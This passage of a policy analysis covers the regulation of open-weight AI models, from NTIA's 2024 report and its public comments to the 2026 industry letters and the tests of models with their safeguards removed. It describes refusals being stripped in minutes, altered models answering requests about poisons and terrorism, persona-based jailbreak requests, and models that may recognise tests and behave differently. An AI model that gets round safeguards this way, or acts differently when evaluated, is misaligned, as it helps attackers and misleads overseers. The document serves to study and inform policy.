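NTIA weighed the marginal risks of open models alongside their marginal benefits, which include privacy, safety research and adaptation to the needs of small communities. Outside auditors can check a developer's safety claims for themselves, and security teams can adapt an open model to look for attacks. NTIA considered access to weights necessary for most useful testing, but not enough for the most thorough kind.

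The economic benefits were less certain. Start-ups can build products on an open model without paying to develop their own. But NTIA doubted that open weights would do much to reduce the biggest companies' dominance in advanced models, because rivals would still lack the chips. Meta expected to spend over $7 billion on specialised chips in 2024 alone, while a proposed national research facility, meant to give academics computing power and data, had a requested budget of $2.6 billion over six years.

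NTIA saw foreign policy risks in both releasing and restricting open models. Rival countries could use American open models in their armed forces and avoid some of the effect of US chip export controls. But if American models were not available, other countries might build their technology on a rival's. NTIA also noted that OpenAI had caught state-linked hackers using ChatGPT, which suggested that keeping weights closed would not stop such groups from using American AI.

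### Three policies and a verdict

NTIA's *Policy Approaches* chapter compares three options. One is for the government to restrict open weights, for example by banning the publication of certain models, controlling their export or requiring developers to release them in stages. Restrictions might keep dangerous models from criminals and rival states, but they could also slow safety research and drive developers abroad, and they would achieve less if other countries did not follow. Some commenters argued that the First Amendment's protection of free speech covers publishing weights. NTIA cited an article by Rozenshtein that disputes any general right to publish them.

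At the other extreme, the government could leave open models alone, or promote them with subsidies and purchasing rules. This would burden developers least and might help universities catch up with companies. But NTIA feared that officials would then be unable to understand new risks or respond to them.

NTIA chose the middle option: to monitor models and build the ability to intervene. It admitted that this would cost the government a lot, that compulsory disclosures could burden small companies and expose trade secrets, and that a badly run programme might spend the money without reducing the risks much.

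In its *Recommendations* chapter, NTIA found that the evidence was not sufficient to conclude that restrictions were appropriate in 2024, "nor that restrictions will never be appropriate in the future". Evidence was scarce because researchers had mostly studied models that were already public, which gave limited information about the next ones, and because models were changing too fast to extrapolate from. Even with a perfect forecast of a model's abilities, officials would not have known how many people would misuse it, or how many others would use it to defend themselves.

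This finding concerned the evidence and did not establish that open weights are safe. NTIA said it could not tell whether their marginal benefits outweighed their marginal risks overall.

### Collect, evaluate, act

NTIA proposed a continuing programme to fill the gap. The government would begin by collecting evidence. It would standardise tests and audits, fund research, and set criteria for which models should be tested before their developers publish the weights. NTIA also wanted audits of the most capable closed models, and wanted them to be compulsory where the law allowed. These audits would give early warning of what open models might be able to do, since open models tend to reach the same abilities later.

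For each risk, officials would keep a file listing one or more indicators, a threshold for each, and possible responses. An indicator could be technical, such as an AI agent's ability to manipulate the world outside its own software. It could also be social, such as how many people use a system or how easily they can buy a dangerous material.

Officials would then compare the indicators with the thresholds. NTIA wanted them to track the "policymaking runway", its term for the time between a new ability appearing in a leading closed model and the same ability appearing in an open one. It also listed ten factors for deciding which models deserve attention. Besides size and computing power, these included the training data, the kinds of information a model can handle, how many people it affects and how well it does on particular tasks. Using these factors, officials should be able to identify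 a small but dangerous model that the order's definition would miss.

If a risk crossed its threshold and substantially outweighed the benefits, the government would consider acting. It might restrict the weights or require a licence before release. If other measures would work better, it might instead control a dangerous material, improve email filters or help victims.

In an appendix, NTIA showed how this might work for the risk that AI helps more people make a weapon. Officials would ask how much expertise someone needs to make the weapon with a model's help, and how easily they can get the materials. The grid below lists the responses to consider. "Weights" means restricting open weights and access to closed models, for certain classes of model. "Materials" means restricting the materials, and "fine-tuning" means placing security controls on how customers fine-tune closed models.

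| Source of materials | Average adult | Bachelor's degree or hobbyist | Master's degree | Doctorate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local shop or internet search | Weights, materials or fine-tuning | Weights, materials or fine-tuning | Weights, materials or fine-tuning | Materials or fine-tuning |
| Specialist supplier, no legal restrictions | Weights, materials or fine-tuning | Weights, materials or fine-tuning | Weights or materials | Materials |
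| Specialist supplier, light regulation | Weights, materials or fine-tuning | Weights, materials or fine-tuning | Weights or materials | Nothing |
| Specialist supplier, heavy regulation | Weights | Weights | Nothing | Nothing |

If a model can guide someone with a relevant master's degree, and the materials come from a specialist supplier that faces no legal restrictions, officials would consider restricting either the weights or the materials. If a later model could guide an average adult, officials would move to the left-hand column. In that column, if the materials are already heavily regulated, the only remaining response is to restrict the models.

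NTIA meant the grid to illustrate the process, not to propose real thresholds. Still, restricting weights appears in 11 of the 16 boxes, so it was more than a theoretical possibility. The template does not specify whether evaluators should remove a model's safeguards before testing it, a choice that matters most for open weights.

### Does missing evidence favour release?

NTIA recommended against holding back model weights when the evidence is thin. There seems to be an argument for waiting in such cases, because a government can lift a mistaken restriction later but cannot get weights back once they are released.

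Whether waiting makes sense depends on what people would learn in the meantime. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that holding Larch back for a year would cost society $10 million in lost benefits, and that releasing it has a 1 percent chance of causing $2 billion of harm. The expected harm is then $20 million. If a year of testing would certainly reveal the danger, waiting is worth it, because it costs $10 million and saves $20 million on average. If testing would catch the danger only half the time, the average saving falls to $10 million and waiting breaks even. If testing would reveal nothing, society loses the $10 million and the developer faces the same risk a year later.

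NTIA's main answer was that a ban on open weights in 2024 would limit the evidence officials needed and make it harder for researchers, regulators and civil society to understand the technology. This is partly convincing, because some effects appear only when many people use a model in ways nobody planned. But researchers could still have studied the models already released, and NTIA itself discussed giving vetted researchers access to weights that the public cannot download. Delaying the release of one unusually capable model would not have stopped most of this research.

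NTIA also argued that the risks would persist if other countries kept publishing weights. That is true in general, but it fits poorly with NTIA's view that many American open models were then more advanced than most foreign closed models. Withholding the best American models would have denied foreign users something they could not easily replace, at least for a while.

NTIA's better answer was to use closed models as an early warning. It agreed that harms from open models are difficult to undo, and that restrictions work best before an ability appears in any open model. It wanted officials to spot a dangerous ability in a closed model and decide what to do before an open model had the same ability. A lack of evidence would then favour release only while closed models showed nothing alarming.

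That plan requires a long enough gap between closed models gaining a capability and open models matching it, and someone to monitor that gap. Commenters who gave NTIA an estimate mostly put the gap at between six months and a year and a half, while Meta said no general estimate was possible. NTIA's inquiry took nine months from the order to the report and produced only recommendations. By 2026, The Decoder was reporting a gap of about four months for cyberattack skills. If an inquiry as long as NTIA's began on the day a closed model first showed such a skill, it would finish about five months after an open model had it too.

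NTIA warned that, unless research and monitoring improved, evidence strong enough to justify restrictions might arrive only after a model with the dangerous ability had been developed or released. It also acknowledged that the government could not yet monitor many of these risks or respond to them effectively. Its case for leaving weights unrestricted in the meantime depended on officials building that capacity quickly. Six months later, a new presidential order (Federal Register, 2025) directed agencies to review their actions under Biden's order and to suspend, revise or rescind any that conflicted with the new administration's policy.

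## What do companies, researchers and civil society tell these inquiries?

People who want to restrict open weights and people who publish them often agree that a determined user can remove a model's refusals, but they disagree about what developers and governments should do in response. The comments NTIA received in March 2024 contain the fullest statements of the main positions. In July 2026, a dispute over Chinese models drew hundreds of companies into the debate, many with a lot of money at stake.

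### Keep the most dangerous models closed

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is a Berkeley non-profit concerned with keeping control of AI systems smarter than people, and it sells no AI products. In its comment to NTIA, MIRI (2024) accepted that the models of the time probably could not cause a catastrophe, but it wanted the agency to set a precedent for later ones. It argued that developers should publish weights only if they can be confident that this will not cause significant harm.

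The argument rests on the limits of testing. Nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it, or rule out an ability afterwards. People also keep finding ways to get more out of finished models, through better prompts, further training or extra software. Because release is irreversible, a developer has to judge a model beforehand by the most help it might ever give its most malicious user.

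MIRI proposed that evaluators, including outsiders, use every available enhancement to try to get a model's help with dangerous tasks. If the model provides meaningful help, its weights should stay private. If it doesn't, and the evaluators have good reason to think they have drawn out everything it can do, the developer may consider it safe from misuse.

Regulators would also need a way to decide which models to worry about. Biden's order used a threshold of 10²⁶ calculations in training. MIRI thought this adequate for the time being, but estimated that the computing needed to train an equally capable model halves about every eight months. At that rate, a model trained two years later could match one that had just reached the threshold while using an eighth of the computing. Regulators would have to keep lowering the threshold, and preferably replace it with a measure of what models can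 do.

Center for AI Policy's *NTIA Comment on Foundation Models With Open Weights* (2024) also called for keeping the weights of high-risk models out of wide circulation. In the best reply, researchers at Stanford and Princeton asked NTIA to look at marginal risk, meaning the risk a model adds beyond what attackers could already do without it (Stanford HAI, 2024). MIRI's test, by contrast, would block a model even if attackers could already get the same help elsewhere.

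That is a good answer for a model that resembles ones already available. It is much weaker for the first open model with a dangerous capability, since people can't download anything similar and most of the risk is additional. The bigger problem with MIRI's proposal is how much confidence it demands. If nobody can know the limits of a model's abilities, hardly any capable model could pass, even if it turned out to be harmless. MIRI did acknowledge that its proposal would hinder outside researchers who use open weights to study safety. It favoured making the models of 2024 more open, and wanted the government to support limited access to the internals of more powerful ones.

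### Test and monitor first

In *Response to NTIA Request for Comment*, Caleb Withers (2024) of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, wanted governments to test claims about the benefits and harms of open weights wherever possible. Withers was interested mainly in what other countries might do with American models.

Withers accepted that users can easily reverse safety training, but he also worried about the capabilities they can add. Models were still poor at sophisticated hacking in 2024, partly because little of the relevant training data was public. A government with its own collection of attack software could fine-tune an open model on it, which might make the model far more dangerous than the published version. A test that only removes the model's refusals would not detect this risk. Withers therefore wanted US officials to assess regularly whether adversaries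 hold such data.

Withers also doubted a common comparison with open-source software. Publishing a program's code lets more people find and fix its flaws, but people cannot read a model's weights as they can read code, and fixing a known weakness is rarely straightforward. Users can also deliberately cause harm with a model that has no flaws.

Withers's advice on trade has held up less well. He suggested encouraging the release of American models that were level with Chinese ones or slightly ahead, and discouraging the release of the most advanced. This depended on a comfortable American lead, and Withers expected rising costs and secrecy to hold open models back. By July 2026, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026), a Chinese open-weight model was approaching the best American performance at a fraction of the cost. There is now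 little difference between an American model slightly ahead of China's and the most advanced American models.

In its comment, MIRI argued against relying on tests, because evaluations cover a tiny part of what a model may be able to do and some models may recognise a test and behave differently. Tests are therefore better at justifying a restriction than at showing that a release is safe. A model that helps with an attack during a test will probably help outside it too, but a model that passes may still be dangerous. NTIA's recommendation to monitor models and prepare to intervene was close to Withers' position.

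### Release in stages or tiers

Some proposals allow for degrees of openness. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025), a report written for the Brussels think tank Centre for Future Generations rather than for an inquiry, proposes that a model's openness depend on how safe its developer can show it to be. Most models would stay open to everyone. If a leading model exceeded a safety threshold but was useful to science, only credentialed researchers could download it, through an application process like the UK Biobank's for sensitive medical data. Other people could experiment with the model in a sandbox, a closed-off system that doesn't give them the weights. A few models might be too dangerous for any of these tiers, and most of the world would never have access to them.

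Özcan and colleagues want government testing bodies to set the thresholds, with lasting help from experts in fields such as chemistry and biology. They illustrate the difficulty with two reports. The US National Academies and the research group RAND both concluded that AI could not yet automate making a biological weapon, but they had studied different kinds of AI, and RAND was much more alarmed. A regulator could have set very different thresholds depending on which report it read.

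Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights* applies a similar idea to the life of one model. The company, led by Mira Murati, would widen access as evidence accumulates and give defenders time to prepare. It describes these kinds of access:

| Access | Who gets it and why | What the developer can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Early use through an interface | Selected defenders, to find and patch weaknesses | Monitor, filter and cut people off |
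| Fine-tuning on the company's machines | Vetted defenders, to build protective tools | Monitor, filter and cut people off |
| Direct study of the model's insides | Vetted safety researchers | Choose who takes part |
| Monitored public use | Anyone, so the company can see how people misuse it | Monitor, filter and cut people off |
| Open weights | Anyone, for any purpose | Very little |

A model doesn't have to pass through these in order, and it may never reach the last row. The company published the full weights of the first model of its own, Inkling, in July 2026. Before the release, it tested versions trained to comply with harmful requests and judged that publishing the weights was unlikely to add material risk beyond that of existing open models.

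Thinking Machines has a commercial interest in this plan. Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026) reported that the company was concentrating on customisation, and that customers could already fine-tune Inkling on its platform. The second row of the table therefore describes a product it sells. The proposal may still be right, because hosted fine-tuning keeps some control that is lost when people can download the model. But the company has not decided what evidence should move a model from one row to the next, or what should stop it. It plans to publish more detailed criteria, and until it does, outsiders have no standard for judging its decisions.

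Staging also achieves less if competitors don't take part, because a company gains little safety by holding back a model if people can download an equally dangerous one. Özcan and colleagues want shared standards for this reason. They point out that Anthropic flagged its closed model Opus 4 as potentially high-risk for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In May 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek updated its open-weight model R1, which then beat Opus 4 on general benchmarks. Those benchmarks don't measure help with weapons, so the comparison is only suggestive.

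Another weakness of vetted downloads is that recipients can leak the weights. Meta intended the weights of its first LLaMA model only for approved researchers, but someone leaked them. MIRI cited this case and warned that each additional person with legitimate access could share the file. Sandboxes avoid this risk but rule out some kinds of research.

### Keep weights open and punish misuse

*Public Interest Comment on the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA)* (Chilson and Whitehair, 2024) argues against regulating models at all. Chilson and Whitehair wrote it for the Abundance Institute, a non-profit that promotes emerging technologies. They argued that harm comes from the use of a model, and that officials know far more about actual harms than about everything a general-purpose model might do. Existing law covers many of these harms. For example, a lender who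 discriminates against racial minorities breaks the law whether or not an AI model made the decision.

Chilson and Whitehair compared AI to electricity. They argued that governments regulate power stations because of the dangers of generating power, but don't limit the supply of electricity to prevent house fires caused by bad wiring, which other laws cover. Similarly, they said, the person who misuses a model should be held responsible, whether the model is open or closed. They also raised a free-speech objection to restrictions.

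The Abundance Institute wanted NTIA to start from a presumption in favour of openness, based on the record of open-source software. One review of 1,607 code bases had found open-source code in 96 percent of them, and another study valued open-source software at more than $8 trillion. The institute also disclosed that it was itself building AI tools on Mistral's open model Mixtral 8x7B, which saved donors' money and kept it from depending on a company whose policies it might oppose.

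The software record is good evidence that openness is useful, but much weaker evidence about its dangers, for the reasons Withers gave. Punishment after the fact also works only if police can find the offender and a court can remedy the harm. Many people who make abusive images with altered models stay anonymous, and nobody could compensate the victims of an epidemic. The comparison with electricity is awkward too, because Chilson and Whitehair's own list of protections includes product recalls, and nobody can recall a model's weights.

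The Center for Data Innovation (2024), a technology think tank, also argued that restrictions would not work. It compared them to US controls in the 1990s, when the government treated encryption software as a munition. Strong encryption spread abroad anyway, and President Clinton took commercial products off the munitions list. The comparison is fair for models that many groups can build, but less convincing for the most advanced ones, which only a few companies can afford to train.

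### The same rules for open and closed models

Civil-liberties groups mostly defended openness without rejecting regulation. The Open Technology Institute (2024), part of the think tank New America, asked for common rules on transparency and accountability for all foundation models. It also wanted officials to study marginal risk and to specify each feared harm, so that a general claim that AI is dangerous would not be enough to justify a restriction. The same week, it joined 46 other groups and academics in a letter urging Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo to protect openness.

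The same rule can affect open and closed developers very differently, though. Any developer can publish test results, but only a closed one can monitor its users or withdraw a faulty model. A rule requiring every developer to monitor users and withdraw faulty models would amount to a ban on open weights, while a rule without those requirements would do little about altered copies. The Open Technology Institute's minimum of transparency and accountability could have either effect, depending on how strictly a regulator interprets "accountability".

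In Hyperdimensional's *Open-Source AI has Overwhelming Support*, Dean Ball, a policy writer who had submitted a comment in favour of open models, criticised the ambiguity of the many comments that endorsed both openness and "appropriate safeguards". Ball thought this position often evaded the trade-off, because the lack of central control that makes open models beneficial also makes their misuse hard to prevent. He preferred to acknowledge the risk and accept it.

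### The letters of July 2026

None of the large closed-model companies asked NTIA to restrict open weights in 2024, according to Ball. OpenAI supported both open and closed release, but commented that keeping control of its models had let it reduce risks it discovered after release, often in ways that would have been impossible with public weights (quoted in Aaronson 2025, *Talking to a Brick Wall*).

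After the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 in July 2026, reports spread that the Trump administration might ban Chinese open-weight models, although a White House official called this baseless speculation. On July 22, nearly 200 start-ups in the new Little Tech Association wrote to the president and two senior officials. The Next Web's *A Chinese model split Silicon Valley. Now the startups are fighting back* reported that the start-ups wanted targeted safeguards instead of a broad ban. They argued that a ban would not stop the models spreading and would leave the market to a few large companies. Many founders rely on cheap Chinese models, and one member predicted that hundreds of companies would "instantly die" under a ban.

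Two days later, Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and 22 other organisations published a longer letter. Google and OpenAI joined over the weekend, and by August 3 there were more than 270 signatories, according to Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). They asked the government to give start-ups and researchers more access to computing power, to invest in shared data and testing tools, and to avoid "premature restrictions" on open models.

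The signatories conceded that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", since a developer loses control of them and altered versions are hard to trace or reverse. But they argued that closed models can also fail, and that defenders need AI as capable as the attackers'. The best example is the Hugging Face break-in, where, according to The Indian Express, closed models refused to help and staff used the Chinese model GLM-5.2 instead. This shows that a defender can badly need a model that won't refuse, but not that defenders gain more than attackers overall. The developer of a closed model might also have solved the problem by giving known security teams special access.

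Anthropic did not sign. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in a July 27 statement that the company had never advocated a ban on open-weight models, and he called those without dangerous capabilities a public good. He argued that stopping American businesses from using Chinese models would only protect companies like his from competition and would do nothing about misuse, because criminals and terrorists are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses.

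Amodei proposed stricter controls on selling chips to China, action against large-scale distillation (training a model on another model's answers) and compulsory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. He disagreed with the signatories' claims about safety because he thought it at least as likely that wide access would help attackers more than defenders, especially in biology, where someone might prepare a virus quickly while a defence could take years. He wanted tests before release to settle such questions.

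That last proposal could be much more restrictive than it sounds, because Amodei did not specify what should happen to a model that fails. If testers remove a model's refusals before testing it and the developer may not publish a model that fails, the policy is close to what MIRI asked for in 2024. If the developer only has to disclose the result, the policy is closer to the Open Technology Institute's position.

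All these companies have commercial reasons for what they ask:

| Respondent | Public position | Commercial interest |
|---|---|---|
| Little Tech Association | No broad ban on Chinese models | Its members save money by using them |
| Nvidia | No premature restrictions | It sells chips to people who train and run models |
| Microsoft and Google | No premature restrictions | They sell access to open models, and Google also makes its own |
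| Hugging Face | No premature restrictions | It hosts open models |
| OpenAI | No premature restrictions | It sells mostly closed models and faces cheaper Chinese competition |
| Anthropic | No ban, but compulsory tests and measures against Chinese developers | It sells closed models and faces cheaper Chinese competition |

The New York Times reported that Anthropic and OpenAI were privately lobbying the government to restrict Chinese open models, according to The Decoder's *US reportedly favors selective bans over blanket restrictions*. The reported lobbying is hard to reconcile with the letter OpenAI signed. It is easier to reconcile with Anthropic's public position, since Amodei openly wanted to hold back Chinese developers by other means, though those means would also weaken some of Anthropic's cheapest competitors. A company's interest in the outcome does not make its argument wrong,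 but it is a reason for officials to ask for the test results and sales figures behind the argument. It is also a reason to notice when companies argue against their own interest, as the letter's signatories did when they conceded the risks.

### How many people wrote, and who they were

The number of comments on NTIA's 2024 consultation is uncertain. NTIA counted 332, while Open Source Initiative's *Compelling responses to NTIA’s AI Open Model Weights RFC* gave 362. Aaronson, a professor at George Washington University, found 326 after removing duplicates and sorted them by type of respondent.

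| Type of respondent | Comments | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Individuals | 241 | 74% |
| Companies | 30 | 9% |
| Think tanks and research groups | 25 | 8% |
| Non-profits and charities | 17 | 5% |
| Business or trade associations | 9 | 3% |
| Other | 4 | 1% |

The individuals were unrepresentative of the public. Aaronson found that most respondents who gave their names had a direct stake, and 81 individuals stayed anonymous. Most people answered only one or two of the 52 questions and sub-questions she counted, and a few sent only tweets or artwork.

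Soon after the consultation closed, Ball ran all 332 comments through the AI model Gemini 1.5 Pro, which estimated that about 80 percent favoured open models. He did not have time to check this by hand, and his own impression was nearer 70 percent. He concluded that openness should be the default and that its critics should carry the burden of proof.

Aaronson cites a 2023 YouGov poll of 1,128 people that found the opposite. Opponents of "open sourcing powerful AI models" outnumbered supporters by about two to one, 47 percent to 23, and the rest did not know. This poll also has problems, because it described open models as ones whose code is public, which is not the same as publishing weights, and it mentioned biological weapons just before asking for an opinion. But the contrast is large enough to show how much a result depends on who answers.

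More importantly, neither majority can establish how dangerous an altered model is. MIRI's ten pages and a tweet each count as one comment. Forty-seven groups and academics signed the letter to Raimondo, but its arguments would have been equally good with five signatories. If 270 companies sign the same letter, officials learn that its policy is popular in the industry, but they get only one set of arguments to check. They could learn more about the risk from a single careful experiment. Counting responses is more useful for other questions, such as how many businesses would lose money under a ban, though officials would still need to see those businesses' accounts.

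Aaronson complained that NTIA's report did not describe the public response, and she found little sign of outreach beyond a few speeches. NTIA did cite specific comments, and it held a listening session for non-profits. Public Knowledge, a digital-rights group that had submitted a comment, praised the range of industry, academic and civil-society views NTIA had heard. The views did come from all three groups, but nearly all were from people who work on technology.

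### Who is missing

Moonshot, DeepSeek and Alibaba did not sign the July 2026 letter, although the dispute was largely about Chinese models. Their absence is perhaps unsurprising, since the letter was about American leadership. But they make many of the leading open-weight models, and could explain what they test before release and whether they check how a model behaves once its refusals are removed. In 2024, Aaronson identified only four individual commenters from outside the United States.

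People who make altered models are also hard to find in the record, though some may be among the 81 anonymous commenters. They could tell officials who asks for these models and why, and perhaps how many users are security researchers, hobbyists or criminals. But they have little to gain by coming forward, so officials learn about their work mostly from people who study it.

The most serious gap in the responses is the lack of input from likely victims. NTIA's firmest evidence of harm concerned sexual images of children and of adults who had not consented, yet Aaronson found that very few consumers or other people with an indirect stake responded. The Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights' *Coalition Comments to NTIA on Open-Source AI Systems* (2024), which came from civil-rights organisations, came closest to representing the people AI systems affect.

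Aaronson draws on the economist Mancur Olson to explain why consultations tend to go this way. People have limited time and spend it on the few issues they care about most. A start-up that might close because of a ban has a strong reason to write to the government, while someone with a small chance of becoming the victim of an altered model has much less reason to, even if millions of people share that risk. Officials could partly make up for this by seeking out people who see many victims, such as police officers who investigate abusive images and insurers who cover losses from cyberattacks.

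## What does testing show about models without safeguards?

NTIA had very few measurements to work with in 2024, but governments, universities, journalists and campaigners have since run many tests on open-weight models. The results confirm that people can remove a model's refusals quickly and cheaply, as most commenters already accepted. Developers can make some safeguards last longer, though this apparently works better for some subjects than others. Testers know a good deal about what a model that doesn't refuse requests can do in a cyberattack, but much less about how far it would help someone cause other kinds of harm.

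Some tests measure a model's willingness to help and others measure its capability, and the two are easily confused. Suppose someone asks an altered copy of Larch, the imaginary model from earlier, how to break into a company's network. A test of willingness might record whether Larch answers, while a test of capability might try the answer on a simulated network. Neither would show whether criminals will break into more real companies because Larch exists. *Guardrails Under Test*, an article about a counter-terrorism benchmark, explains that a model's capability limits the help it could give, while its safeguards and disposition determine how much of that help it does give. Removing the safeguards lets a user get all the help the model is capable of giving, but doesn't make the model more capable.

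### How quickly the refusals go

In May 2026, the Financial Times removed the safeguards from Meta's Llama 3.3 in less than ten minutes, without specialist hardware. The newspaper ran its tests with the AI safety group Alice, according to The Irish Times' *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes*. The altered model answered questions about a poison that the original had refused to discuss. An altered version of Google's Gemma 3 answered a question about a chemical attack, wrote code for stealing credit card details and produced stories describing child sexual abuse.

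These tests showed that the altered models would answer, not that their answers would have worked. But it matters that a newspaper could remove the safeguards, and do so quickly. Kawin Ethayarajh, who teaches applied AI at the University of Chicago's business school, told the Financial Times that removing safeguards may once have taken an informed and persistent person, but is now much easier for the average person.

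Neither company disputed the result. Google called the problem a known technical challenge for all open models and said it tests its own rigorously before launch. Meta declined to comment. A person close to the company said it assesses what its models can do before releasing them, and holds back any that pose a "catastrophic" risk unless it finds sufficient ways to reduce that risk. This defence is based on capability, since removing a model's safeguards matters less if the model can't do anything terrible.

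A broader study suggests that the two models were not unusual. Researchers at the University of Waterloo and FAR.AI, a non-profit that studies AI security, tested 21 of the most popular open-weight language models and defeated the built-in safeguards of every one, according to the university's *Tests raise fears open AI models could be ‘used at scale’* (2026). The university's *Major security weaknesses found in leading open AI models* adds that even the best protections now available had flaws.

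Altered copies also appear online much sooner than they used to. In 2024 an altered copy took more than 24 days on average to appear after a new model's release, and the average is now under three days, according to ENTER.CO's *IA y terrorismo*. An altered copy of one Alibaba model appeared in a day. The maker of one removal tool told the Financial Times that he had removed the safeguards from Google's Gemma 4 within 90 minutes of its release.

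This leaves officials little time to study a model before altered copies spread. CAISI finished its report on GLM-5.2 about three weeks after the model came out, which is fast for a government, but at the current average, altered copies of a new model would be online for most of that time.

The number of altered models is harder to establish. The toolmaker counts more than 3,500 made with his software, with 13 million downloads in total. *Uncensored AI in the Wild* (2025) examined 8,608 model repositories (pages that each hold a model's files) on Hugging Face and found a growing number of models adapted to get round their safety training. By late September 2026 the site had more than 29,000 repositories advertising models as uncensored or without safeguards, according to CBS News' *Researchers asked AI models to help with terrorist operations*. That is more than four times the number Stokel-Walker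 reported for July, and the real total is unlikely to have grown so much in two months. The counts depend on which labels people search for, and one altered model can appear many times in different sizes and formats. Downloads are also a poor guide to the number of users, since one person or automated system can download the same file repeatedly.

### A test of willingness to help terrorists

The largest of these studies comes from Tech Against Terrorism, a London non-profit that works to disrupt terrorist activity online. In October 2026 it published the second edition of a benchmark that measures how models respond to someone planning an attack. It tested 162 models and ranked 134 of them, according to LBC's *'Nazi coach on call'*. They included closed models, open-weight models as released by their developers, and 13 open-weight models with their safeguards removed.

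The researchers wrote just over 200 requests and put each to the models in three ways, for a total of 627. The user openly admits to being a terrorist in one version, presents the request as part of a clandestine operation in another, and claims to be a safety researcher in the third. Each model got a score out of 100 for how consistently it refused, with more weight on more serious subjects.

The National's *Test shows AI models likely to give advice for terrorist attacks* (2026) reported that 81 of the 134 models failed, another 51 gave some useful advice, and only two, both from Anthropic, passed. A model failed if it scored below 90 or gave even one complete, specific answer about a mass-casualty subject, so it could refuse 626 of the 627 requests and still fail. Such a demanding standard may be reasonable for questions about mass murder, but the models that failed mostly don't help,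 although "three in five models failed" sounds as if they usually do.

The share of requests that got a usable answer is more informative. The figures for altered models come from BNT's *Колко лесно могат да бъдат заобиколени защитите на изкуствения интелект срещу тероризъм?* (2026).

| Model and user | Requests that got a usable answer |
|---|---|
| Standard models, user admits to being a terrorist | 1.9% |
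| Standard models, user claims to be a safety researcher | 16.9% |
| Models with their safeguards removed | 87% to 92% |

All 13 altered models failed. The study comes closest to a controlled experiment when it compares two copies of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, which started with the same training and differ mainly in whether they refuse. The original scored 97 out of 100 and the altered copy scored about 3.

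Removing the safeguards makes the most difference to someone who admits what they are planning. That person gets a usable answer from standard models about one time in fifty and from altered ones about nine times in ten. A real terrorist would presumably lie, and someone willing to lie already gets an answer from standard models about one time in six. An altered model raises their success rate roughly fivefold, which is a large increase but far smaller than the fall from 97 to 3 would lead one to expect.

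The altered Llama, whose score fell from 97 to 3, is not necessarily as dangerous as other models with the same score. It is a small model from 2024, and the change left its knowledge roughly the same. According to CBS News, Tech Against Terrorism acknowledges that the benchmark records whether a model supplies the requested material, not whether anyone could use it. A detailed plan that would fail in practice could therefore count against a model.

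An earlier edition of the benchmark, Tech Against Terrorism's *AI TERRORISM BLIND SPOT* (2026), published in July, tried to measure more directly how useful models' responses would be in practice. Researchers put almost 2,500 requests to 27 models and judged that around a third of the responses gave more help than a person could easily find by searching the web. Full refusals made up 57 percent of responses, and in another 15 percent the model began by refusing but then supplied the material. Two altered models complied with 89 and 100 percent of requests.

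The July percentages for standard models are much higher than October's, but the two editions used different models and different sets of requests, so the drop doesn't show that models became safer. The July edition covered only 26 of the 151 kinds of terrorist use that the group had identified. It tested only in English and asked single questions without following them up, so a persistent user might have got more from the models.

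Both editions cast doubt on the idea that open-weight models are less safe as released. In July, a model's performance did not depend on whether it was open or closed. In October, CBS News reported similar scores for the two groups, although ENTER.CO reported that the big companies' closed models did better on average. The large, consistent difference was between altered and unaltered models.

Yacine Jernite of Hugging Face welcomed the benchmark as one signal among many, but objected to treating altered models as harmful. A model may refuse a harmless request because it resembles a dangerous one, as the closed models did after the break-in at Hugging Face, so people can have good reasons to want fewer refusals. Jernite is right that the scores don't measure harm. But these requests were about planning attacks and radicalising people, and a model that answers nine in ten of them has lost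 much more than a few mistaken refusals.

### Making safeguards last

Because safety training is easy to undo, researchers have looked for safeguards that survive after someone downloads the weights. One approach adds a stronger kind of training at the end, designed so later fine-tuning can't reverse it. AISI reports that people can undo the current versions in minutes with very little data.

The more promising approach is to prevent the model from learning the dangerous material at all. In outline, it works like this:

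1. The developer decides which subjects the model should not know about.
2. Software screens the training data, which may include a large part of the public web, and removes documents on those subjects.
3. The developer trains the model on what remains.
4. Testers check that the model lacks the dangerous knowledge and still does well at everything else.
5. Testers then fine-tune the model on harmful material, as an attacker would, to see how easily it learns what it missed.

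The last step tests whether a safeguard lasts after release. AISI, EleutherAI and the University of Oxford used this kind of attack to measure the tenfold advantage of filtering over defences added after training. The filtering did not significantly reduce the model's performance on other tasks. AISI notes that Anthropic also found that filtering could reduce harmful abilities while preserving useful ones.

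The figure of ten compares two defences, one of which is very weak, so it does not mean that a filtered model is ten times safer. An attacker only has to stop an ordinary model refusing, but with a filtered model they have to find the missing material and teach it to the model. That takes more data, more computing and some idea of which material is correct. A well-equipped group might still manage this, but a casual user probably would not.

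Filtering also has drawbacks, and a single study can't settle how serious they are. Screening software misses some dangerous documents and throws out some useful ones, and at the scale of the web even a low error rate affects a lot of text. The developer has to decide to filter before the most expensive stage of training, so it can't cheaply apply the method to a finished model. Filtering also leaves the model able to read, so if a user gives it a document on the missing subject, it may be able to work from that.

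Ethayarajh raised a different objection, telling the Financial Times that a model without dangerous knowledge might be too "naive" to notice when someone is using it for malicious purposes. This is a drawback for the unaltered model, which can't refuse a request it doesn't recognise as dangerous. It matters less once someone has removed the model's refusals, because the model will then answer even the requests it recognises as dangerous, and knowing little about the subject will make its answers worse.

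Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta have reported looking into filtering some harmful material, but when AISI reviewed the subject in 2025, they had not published details of their methods or how well the filtering worked. AISI therefore considers full-access audits nearly as important as filtering. In these audits, outsiders get the weights before release, fine-tune the model for harmful purposes and measure the worst it can do. Developers learn from an audit whether a safeguard will last, although the audit doesn't make it more durable. Tech Against Terrorism wants developers to test how hard it is to remove each model's safeguards and to publish the results.

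### Moonshot's filtered model

Moonshot AI provided an unusually clear before-and-after comparison in October 2026. The company noticed that its models kept getting better at finding and exploiting software flaws with more training, although it had not set out to teach them hacking. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) attributes the improvement to security material in the general data used midway through training and to security exercises in reinforcement learning, the stage at which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success.

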